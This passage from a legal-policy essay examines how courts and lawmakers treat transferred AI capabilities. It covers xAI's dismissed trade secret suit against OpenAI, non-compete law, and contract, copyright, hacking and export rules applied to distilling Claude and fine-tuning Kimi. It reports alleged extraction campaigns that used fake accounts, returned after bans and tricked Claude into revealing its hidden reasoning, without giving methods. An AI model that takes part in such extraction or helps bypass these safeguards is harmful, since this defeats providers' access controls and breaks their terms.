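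If each assumption had a 60% chance of being right given the ones before it, all three would hold only about 22% of the time (0.6³). Lin, who didn't calculate a probability, required facts that tended to rule out the innocent explanations and found none. The innocent explanation for the label seems strained, because most people would take "confidential" on slides about Grok to mean xAI's information. The other two assumptions are harder to support, especially as xAI didn't give the court the slides. Lin contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a company allegedly received a technical report marked with its competitor's name and an instruction not to show it to others.

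The court added that OpenAI wouldn't be liable even if it had known it was hearing trade secrets, because passively receiving a secret doesn't count as acquiring it. This reasoning is more open to argument, since an employer that asks for a technical presentation and fills the room with specialists is doing more than passively receiving information. But the case would have failed anyway, because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI knew it was hearing secrets.

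Lin gave xAI no further chance to revise the complaint. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the lawsuit baseless and part of a harassment campaign by Musk. No appeal appears to have been reported. The dismissal doesn't show that OpenAI's models contain nothing of xAI's, because the case ended before xAI could examine OpenAI's records.

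### From holding a secret to using it

A new employer may have no use for stolen code. For example, xAI wrote its software for its own computers and models, and OpenAI has its own. Using the code would also leave copies and messages that investigators might find. A recruit may take files as a keepsake, as a reference, or to impress a new boss, and then never open them.

Lin warned that if a court inferred use from hiring alone, employers would face potential liability whenever a recruit had secretly taken something from a previous job. Requiring evidence of use beyond the hiring itself can also disadvantage a company that acts quickly. The restraining order helped keep Li out of OpenAI, which, Beck Reed Riden points out, left xAI unable to argue that Li had used the files there. Still, preventing the use of its secrets is probably better for a company than winning damages later.

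Companies in other industries have used what they could observe of a competitor's product as evidence that it used their trade secrets. Autodesk, which makes design software, persuaded a court to let its case proceed by pointing to bugs in a competitor's product that were identical to bugs in its own. In 2019 the self-driving car company WeRide won a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided, against a company founded by its former chief executive. The new company had demonstrated advanced driving just ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. The new company had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, where WeRide's code would need it to be.

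Rapid progress would be poor evidence against OpenAI. The company had introduced reasoning models in 2024, well before Li's interview, so an improvement in its reinforcement learning a few months later would have been unremarkable. Rapid progress would be stronger evidence against a hypothetical startup that matched Grok 4 ten weeks after hiring Li, with few staff and little computing power.

An examiner with access to OpenAI's training code, settings and records of experiments could search them for xAI's files without understanding how the finished model works. Beck Reed Riden argues that AI makes the use of a trade secret especially hard to prove because even developers don't understand how their models work. But the model's complexity matters for a different question, how much a stolen method improved it. To answer that, OpenAI would have to train the model again without the method.

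In *Waymo v. Uber*, the best-known earlier case, there was evidence about the product as well as the files. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving in 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, sued after a supplier accidentally sent it a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's. The companies settled during the trial in 2018, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether Uber had used the files. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one document.

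### Linwei Ding's uploads

Prosecutors can win a trade secret case without proving that anyone used the secret. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had taken files about the computing systems Google uses to train its AI models, including the design of its chips and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together.

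Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes program on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's records could connect those uploads to Ding. Meanwhile, Ding founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that the company could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

This was good evidence of what Ding took and meant to do with it, which was all the law required. Under the criminal statute, unauthorised copying or uploading is itself an offence if the person intends to benefit someone other than the owner and knows that this will harm the owner. For economic espionage, the person must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Neither offence requires a finished product. xAI, by contrast, had to connect the copying to a different company.

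The conviction therefore doesn't show that any Chinese model gained a capability from Google. Even if Ding's company had built the supercomputer, the benefit would have been hard to detect in a model. Better infrastructure makes training cheaper or faster, which can improve every skill a little without giving the model any feature recognisable as Google's.

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. The verdict suggests that the jury thought a company can share information widely among its staff and still protect it as a trade secret. This matters to AI laboratories because researchers who can see only their own part of a project work more slowly.

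Know-how that nobody has put in a file can also be stolen, for example by recording conversations. Prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

### Keeping someone out of a job

An employer that can't prove its trade secrets have been used may ask a court to prevent their use. Under a theory called inevitable disclosure, the employer argues that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that the person can't do it without using those secrets.

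The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, which PepsiCo won in 1995. William Redmond, a senior manager who knew PepsiCo's plans for its sports drinks, had accepted a job at Quaker, which made the competing drink Gatorade. Although nobody accused him of taking files, a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months. The court reasoned that he could hardly make decisions for Quaker without drawing on PepsiCo's plans. His lack of candour about the move also influenced the court.

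California rejects the theory of inevitable disclosure. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court refused to apply it to a sales executive who had moved between lock makers, because it would give an employer the effect of a non-compete clause that the employee had never signed. OpenAI's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025) argued that xAI's original complaint was in substance an inevitable disclosure claim. This was fair for the parts about people who had simply changed jobs, but less so for the parts about Li and Fraiture, whom xAI accused of copying files.

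Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal court can order someone not to use or disclose a trade secret, but it can't prevent them from taking a job. It can attach conditions to the job only if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because of what they know. The order also can't conflict with state laws that protect people's freedom to work.

The order against Li roughly followed this pattern, although it also enforced Li's confidentiality agreement. It barred Li from working on generative AI only until xAI confirmed that its files were gone. After that, Li could have started the job regardless of what Li remembered. But OpenAI withdrew the offer, so even a temporary restriction can lead to someone losing a job.

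Another California judge took a narrower approach in April 2026, in a dispute between two companies that label data for AI developers. One had interviewed and then hired an employee of the other. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the defendants not to use, disclose or destroy any confidential information allegedly obtained that way. The ban on destroying it preserves the kind of evidence that xAI never got to see.

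To enforce a non-compete clause, an employer only has to show where the person now works, and doesn't have to prove that secrets were taken. State rules vary widely. California treats nearly all such clauses as void, including those signed elsewhere, while a 2025 Florida law allows restrictions of up to four years for some highly paid staff. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

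### Protecting investment or letting people move

The argument for strict rules is that research costs more than hiring the people who did it. In the earlier example, a recruit who remembered another laboratory's failed experiments saved the new employer 7.5 tests on average. If each test costs $1 million, the new employer saves an average of $7.5 million. A laboratory that expects competitors to hire its staff for this knowledge may do less research, or hide results from its own staff.

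Jessica Jeffers found some evidence for this concern in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024), which studied changes in how strictly US states enforced non-competes. Where enforcement became stricter, established companies that depended on skilled staff invested more in equipment. But fewer people left to start new companies, so the rules also protected established companies from competition.

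In *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (2018), Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay compared inventors in states whose courts had accepted inevitable disclosure with inventors elsewhere. They found that the doctrine reduced innovation, as measured by patents. Their results fitted the explanation that people have less reason to do impressive work if it can't help them get a job elsewhere. Those who favour loose rules argue that ideas are worth more when people can combine them with what they learn elsewhere, but the study didn't find that innovation fell because inventors moved less and so combined fewer ideas. Companies may also have kept more inventions secret instead of patenting them, which would make the decline look larger than it was.

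Neither study covers modern AI laboratories, which differ in that much of their spending goes on processors and training runs. When an engineer leaves, the company keeps the processors and the weights, so the investment argument is strongest for experimental results. Many of these results lose their value quickly, as other laboratories find the same thing or a new model makes them irrelevant. A few months of paid leave would probably protect most of what a departing researcher knows. A four-year ban would add little protection while keeping the researcher out of the field for several generations of models.

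Loose rules also make it easier for new laboratories to form. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in California, where OpenAI couldn't have used a non-compete clause to stop them. Under Florida's rules, some of them might have had to wait until 2025.

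## How the law decides whose capability it is

A company that thinks a competitor has taken a capability can use several kinds of law, including trade secret law, and each depends on a different fact. Contract law depends on whether someone broke a promise, copyright law on whether a person wrote the copied material, and one EU rule on how much computing a developer used. How much of a new model's ability came from an old one hardly matters, except when a court sets damages.

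Kimi and Composer 2 make good test cases. Suppose Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's replies, which it got through fake accounts. Kimi is then a distilled model, while Composer 2 is a fine-tuned one that Cursor trained from published weights. Their likely positions, under US law except in the last row, are:

| Body of law | What matters | Kimi, if Anthropic is right | Composer 2 |
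|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whether the developer broke terms it had accepted | Probably a breach | Depends on Cursor's agreement |
| Copyright | Whether anyone owns the copied material | Most replies probably have no owner | Unclear, as weights may have no author |
| Trade secrets | Whether the information was secret, and how the developer got it | Possible claim over hidden reasoning | No claim over published weights |
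| Computer access | Whether the developer had permission to use the system | Fairly strong claim | No claim |
| Export control | Whether a controlled item left the country | Probably no violation | No violation |
| EU AI Act | How much computing the developer used | Moonshot's model | Cursor's model |

### Terms of service and licences

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using a model's outputs to develop competing models. They also assign their rights in the outputs, "if any", to customers who follow the terms. A provider suing a distiller for breach of contract therefore wouldn't need to own the outputs, only to show that the distiller had promised not to use them this way.

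The promise binds whoever made it, including a company whose staff opened accounts for it under false names. It doesn't normally bind anyone else. SenseTime allegedly bought other people's saved conversations with Claude, and such a buyer may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. The same is true of a developer who finds Claude's answers on a forum. Anthropic could sue the reseller. It could also argue that the buyer knowingly caused the reseller to break its contract, but for that it would need evidence of what the buyer knew.

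Proving a breach is easier than proving a loss. Contract damages are meant to put the injured company where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Suppose Kimi takes $100 million of business a year from Claude, and would have taken $80 million without Claude's text. The breach then cost Anthropic $20 million a year. Moonshot would no doubt reply that its own engineers deserve nearly all the credit, and that Kimi would have taken $95 million without the text. Settling the dispute would require testing how Kimi would have done without Claude's text, and only Moonshot could run that experiment. US courts don't award lost profits that are largely guesswork, and a US judgment is hard to collect from a company whose assets are in China. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when it made its first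 accusations.

Copyright law can also block a contract claim. Genius, a song lyrics website, suspected Google of copying its transcriptions, so it watermarked them with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. The pattern turned up in lyrics that Google displayed. Genius didn't own the copyright in the songs, so it sued over its terms of service, which banned copying. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim in 2022, holding that Genius was really trying to enforce a copyright, which only the copyright's owner can do.

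An AI provider could argue that its customers promise not to build a competitor, which is different from promising not to copy. Courts have enforced website terms in other cases. In 2022 a California judge found that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by having contractors use fake profiles. But Genius lost its case despite having very strong proof of copying.

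Licences for open weights contain promises too. Moonshot lets almost anyone use Kimi K2.5 for free, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. Moonshot described Cursor's access as part of a commercial partnership, so Cursor may have had different terms.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires developers who distribute a model trained using Llama or its outputs to begin the model's name with "Llama". Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron follows this rule. The names of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama models include the word but don't begin with it. The rule applies equally to reused weights and distillation and sets no minimum, so even a small amount of Llama's text in the training data could trigger it. The name is therefore a poor guide to how much of a model's capability came from Llama.

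### Who owns a reply or a set of weights

To win a copyright case in the United States, a company must own a valid copyright and show that the other side copied original parts of the work. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts often infer it from the other side's access to the work and the similarity between the two works. A provider's records can be excellent evidence of access. Similarity is harder to show, because copyright protects the wording of a text and not the methods it explains. Nobody can own a copyright in the ability to repair programs, and a student model that learns this ability from Claude may never repeat one of Claude's sentences.

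A distiller has to store the replies to train on them, and those copies are easier to challenge. But a copyright claim requires someone to own the copyright in the replies. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, listing an AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court in Washington held that the author of a copyrighted work must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. The US Copyright Office had concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not normally give a person enough control over the result to make them its author.

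Under American law, most replies to a distiller's automated prompts therefore probably have no copyright owner. Anthropic can't fix this by changing its terms, because it can't keep a copyright that doesn't exist. This may differ in Britain, where a 1988 law gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for creating it.

It is also unclear whether weights have an author under copyright law, because people choose the training data, the model's design and many settings, but software calculates each of the billions of numbers. If weights have no author, an open-weight licence is only a contract, and someone who gets the file from a third party without accepting the licence might be able to ignore it. If they do have an author, a fine-tuned model made without permission would probably infringe copyright, and comparing its weights with the original's would be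 close to ideal evidence.

The closest court case about training a competitor is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of points in court decisions. Ross wanted to build a rival search tool. To train it, Ross bought about 25,000 sets of legal questions and answers that a contractor's lawyers had written using the headnotes. Like a company that distills a rival's model, Ross trained its system on material derived from a competitor's product.

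Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He rejected the defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, mainly because Ross meant to compete with Westlaw. Ross appealed, and a federal appeals court in Philadelphia heard the case in December 2025.

Bibas's reasoning about competition would help Anthropic, since Kimi competes with Claude at least as directly as Ross did with Westlaw. But Thomson Reuters won because human editors had written the headnotes. Anthropic could probably show the same kind of harm, but probably not that it owns anything the distiller copied.

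### Secrets behind a public service

Trade secret law doesn't require a human author, so it avoids this problem. But it does allow reverse engineering, such as buying a competitor's machine and taking it apart to learn how it works. Distillers could argue that sending Claude questions and studying the answers is also reverse engineering. Trade secret law may allow this even when a contract forbids it. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal judge in California held that breaking a promise not to reverse engineer a product did not by itself amount to "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret.

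*Compulife v. Newman* is the best precedent for the other side. Compulife sold access to a database of life insurance prices and also ran a website that gave anyone free quotes. A competitor hired someone to write a program that requested a quote for every combination of customer details in two postal areas, more than 43 million in all. In 2020 a federal appeals court in Atlanta held that this could be improper means even though each quote was public. The court reasoned that Compulife had in effect invited people to request as many quotes as a human could, but a robot can collect far more. It upheld a finding of misappropriation in 2024.

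Anthropic's accusations resemble the Compulife case in scale, and fake accounts look worse than a program that visits a public website. But the 43 million quotes were a large piece of Compulife's database, which was the secret, while a million of Claude's answers aren't a piece of its weights. Anthropic would have to identify some other secret that the answers revealed, even though it sells those answers to customers who have no general duty to keep them confidential. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether outputs collected in this way can be trade secrets.

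Claude's hidden reasoning fits trade secret law much better. Anthropic takes reasonable steps to protect it by withholding it from everyone and trying to block extraction. Tricking Claude into revealing it also looks more like bypassing a safeguard than examining a product. The legal case would therefore be strongest for the same material that experiments found most useful to a student model.

Cursor took nothing secret when it used Kimi K2.5, because Moonshot had published the weights. Mistral, by contrast, could have had a claim against whoever leaked Miqu's weights, but a claim against people who downloaded them later would have weakened as copies spread.

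### Fake accounts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids people from using a computer without authorisation or beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to see information doesn't break the act by using that information for a forbidden purpose. A genuine US customer who distils Claude probably breaks Anthropic's terms but not the act.

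A company that returns under new false names after Anthropic has banned it is in a much worse legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that a company's continued access was unauthorised after Facebook had told it to stop collecting data and had blocked its network addresses. Just Security suggests that the law applied in that case, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may fit distillation more directly than trade secret law does, though US prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China.

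The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is little help in deciding where a capability came from. Someone who used a stolen card and a false name to ask Claude for recipes could break the same rule as a distiller. In civil cases, the Supreme Court's reading of "loss" in *Van Buren* centres on technological harm, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion and repairing the system. Anthropic might recover its investigators' wages, but probably not the value of whatever Kimi had learned.

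### Whether an answer is an export

US export rules control items, which can be goods, software or technical information. Sending Claude's weights to Beijing would be an export. When someone in Beijing asks Claude a question, the weights stay in the data centre and only the reply is sent. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export administration, as saying, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model." A reply could still be an export if it contained controlled technical information, but a reply that repairs an ordinary program doesn't contain any.

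Export restrictions can also make a hosted model unavailable, as when they led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for part of June. This is a clumsy way to prevent copying because it shut out honest customers as well as distillers.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill from Representative Michael Lawler, would extend export controls to some uses of US technology over the internet. Osmonbekov says the bill covers foreign access to a controlled item through a cloud computing service when using it "could pose a serious risk" to national security. The obvious target is a Chinese company that rents restricted processors abroad. If officials also treated a hosted model as a controlled item, they could require a licence to query it. The bill was in committee in June 2026. Even if it passes, a violation would depend on who used which item and how dangerous the use was, and the government wouldn't have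 to show that anyone had trained a model on the answers.

The Commerce Department can also put a company on its Entity List, which restricts what US suppliers may sell to it. The department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company acts against US national security or foreign policy. Just Security argues that the published evidence about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already seems to meet this standard. That is plausible, because the standard is much easier to meet than the standard of proof in a lawsuit and doesn't require showing that Moonshot's Kimi model improved.

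A listing wouldn't stop the copying by itself. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but if Anthropic is right, Zhipu was still distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. Cutting a company off from American chips punishes it but may also give it more reason to distil, since another model's outputs can partly replace computing power. Just Security points out that listed Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to carry on restricted activities.

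### What Washington has done so far

In the White House memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios told federal agencies that the government would share information about distillation with US companies, help them coordinate their defences and develop best practices. The memo also committed the administration to "explore a range of measures" to hold distillers accountable. According to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026), the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad and sent a formal complaint to Beijing. China's embassy called the accusations "pure slander".

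Uren considered the promises reasonable but weak, and thought the government should also have strengthened chip controls. It may have left these out because President Trump was about to meet President Xi Jinping. According to Axios, Kratsios also argued that companies building on distillation should have little confidence in their models as defences improve.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April, would go further by having the government identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks". According to FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, the government would publish the companies' names, and the companies would become eligible for the Entity List and for sanctions that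 freeze their assets.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Its practical effect might be modest. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying out the bill would require about five more federal staff and cost $35 million through 2031. The office expected the penalties to apply to very few additional people and companies.

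The *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, is stricter. Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 5 August with two other senators. The Commerce Department would have to identify the attackers within 180 days of the bill becoming law and put them on the Entity List within 210 days of that date. The president would also have to freeze the attackers' US assets, but could waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that the waiver was in the national interest.

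Under both bills, an owner can be any US person or company with enough intellectual property or contractual rights to restrict access to a model, so Anthropic would qualify even if nobody holds a copyright in Claude's answers. They define an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model, if the extractor evades access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid such use. Officials wouldn't have to show that the second model improved.

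They could also infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of requests, coordinated accounts, a focus on particular capabilities, or timing that matches another model's development. Anthropic already uses these signs, but heavy use of Claude for ordinary programming could produce several of them, as with Alibaba's traffic.

The bills would cover only some of the ways capabilities are transferred. They wouldn't cover fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, because Moonshot published its weights, or copying a closed Chinese model, because the owner has to be American. A US company that distilled Claude against Anthropic's terms wouldn't face these penalties, since they apply only to foreigners. The bills would therefore protect American models from foreign companies without creating a general right to a capability.

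A third, milder proposal is the AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. Harrigan told Johnson that rivals can use distillation to get within six to 12 months of the US companies for 5 to 10% of the spending, but no published evidence supports a figure that precise.

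None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill in mid-November. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, and none appears to have been added for that reason since. Zhipu was listed for a reason other than distillation.

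Bills on chip exports have moved faster through Congress. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Senator Tim Scott approved attaching three of them on 3 December to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. One would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The BLADE Act wasn't among the three, although Scott is a sponsor and chairs the committee that has it.

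### Counting computing in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on whoever provides a general-purpose AI model, so regulators need to know when a modified model has a new provider. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the result if its own training used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

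Developers measure this computing in arithmetic operations. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that modifies it becomes a provider only once its own training passes a third of that, or 10²⁵. By Cursor's account, its own training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as the base model, which is nine times the cutoff. If a company can't find out how much computing the original took, the cutoff is a third of the threshold the rules set for that type of model, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the most powerful models.

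The line is easy to apply and sensible for assigning paperwork, since a company that has done that much training knows things about the model that the original developer doesn't. It would be a bad measure of where a capability came from, because training as brief as s1's can improve a model greatly without coming near the line. Small changes can also add up without any company crossing it. If three companies modify a model in turn, each adding a fifth of the computing used to train the original, the rule, read literally, makes none of them a provider, even though the final model has had 60% more training than the original.

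Distillation almost disappears when regulators count operations. The developer of a distilled model is simply its provider, and the teacher's developer has no role. The AI Act does count the computing that goes into writing synthetic training data, but the amount is tiny. Suppose R1 writes 800,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each. It uses about 37 billion weights for every token, and each weight takes roughly two operations:

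800,000 × 10,000 × 2 × 37 billion ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is about 1/17,000 of 10²⁵, although DeepSeek's smaller models gained a great deal from about that many examples.

The European Commission's template for the training data summaries that providers must publish deals with distillation more directly. It includes questions on whether they trained on text from other AI models, including through distillation, and which models those were. A company that had secretly distilled Claude would have to admit it or give a false answer. Regulators would still need a way to check the answer, and outside tests of which models it was distilled from are not yet reliable enough on their own.

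### What makes a model Chinese or American

Customs officials have long had to decide where a product comes from when it was made in several countries. The usual US test is substantial transformation, under which a product comes from the last country where someone turned it into a new article with a different name, character or use. In an early case, the brewer Anheuser-Busch had imported corks, then cleaned and treated them so that they wouldn't spoil its beer. The Supreme Court held in 1908 that this hadn't turned the corks into a new article.

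The test applied to the treated cork gives no clear answer for Composer 2. The model has a new name and a narrower use than Kimi K2.5, but whether it has a new character is debatable, because Kimi could already write code and Composer 2 does it better. For software that the government buys, US customs officials have generally looked at where the company compiled its source code into a working program, not where the programmers lived. If they treated training the same way, Composer 2 would come from wherever Cursor's processors were. But a Kimi model that Moonshot trained in a rented data centre in Malaysia would then be Malaysian, which people worried about Chinese AI would not accept. In a distilled model, the teacher's text would count as an ingredient that training had transformed into something else.

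Customs duties rarely matter for a downloaded file, but governments also decide which models their agencies may buy. Some of these purchasing rules apply to companies rather than models. Just Security describes a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies that is the basis for purchasing restrictions taking effect in 2026 and 2027. Such a rule can exclude a listed company's own products without clearly covering an American product built on that company's weights.

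An agency that banned any model "derived from" a Chinese one would have to define "derived." If the definition covered only reused weights, the ban would apply to Composer 2, and a third party could check by comparing weights. If it also covered training on outputs, the ban would apply to Inkling, assuming Inkling did learn from Kimi's text, but the agency would have no reliable test for other cases. The definition should depend on what the agency is worried about. Copied weights can carry hidden flaws, and a distilled model can also pick up some of its teacher's habits. But an agency that wants to avoid paying a Chinese company needs to look at contracts, because free weights may bring that company no money.

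### The charge of a double standard

US developers trained their models on other people's books, articles and programs, mostly without asking, so critics argue that the developers can't object when someone trains on text their models generate. After Anthropic's accusations in February 2026, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", as quoted by Just Security. Anthropic had settled a lawsuit brought by authors for about $3,000 a book and faced a separate one over material from Reddit, according to Lichtenberg.

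In June 2025, in a lawsuit brought by authors, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, because the model learned from them to write something new, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. If a developer may train on a copyrighted novel, it seems odd to stop a competitor from training on a model's answers, which nobody owns.

Part of the reply is that fair use is a defence only against copyright claims, so it doesn't excuse breaking a contract, opening accounts with stolen cards or returning after a ban. Just Security stresses the tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and adds that authors can sue American developers in American courts, as many have. These differences are real, but they concern how the distillers got the text and don't show that Anthropic has any better claim to what Claude can do than a novelist has to what Claude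 learned from the novel. The contract argument can also be made against AI developers, because many websites had terms against scraping.

Competition is a more promising way to distinguish distillation from training on copyrighted work. A reader who wants a particular novel won't usually accept a chatbot instead, while a company that wants a coding model may well choose Kimi over Claude. The court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* based its decision largely on this difference. But the distinction won't always protect AI developers, because news publishers and illustrators say that AI products do take their customers. Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta in another case brought by authors in June 2025, warned that a flood of machine-written books could make training without permission unlawful in many cases. A developer that condemns distillation because it creates competing products has to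 accept the same argument from a newspaper.

Just Security's main reply is that the US government has its own interest in keeping advanced capabilities from China's military, whatever Anthropic did to authors. This is a good answer to the claim that the government may not act, but it doesn't justify the word "theft" in the House bill's title. A government can have good reasons to keep a capability from a rival even if no company owns it.

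The objection therefore defeats the claim that a model's abilities belong to its developer in a way that a writer's work does not belong to the writer, but it does not justify using fake accounts. A developer could avoid the objection by paying for what it trains on and charging others for the right to distil. Moonshot and Cursor's partnership shows that companies can make such deals, at least for weights.
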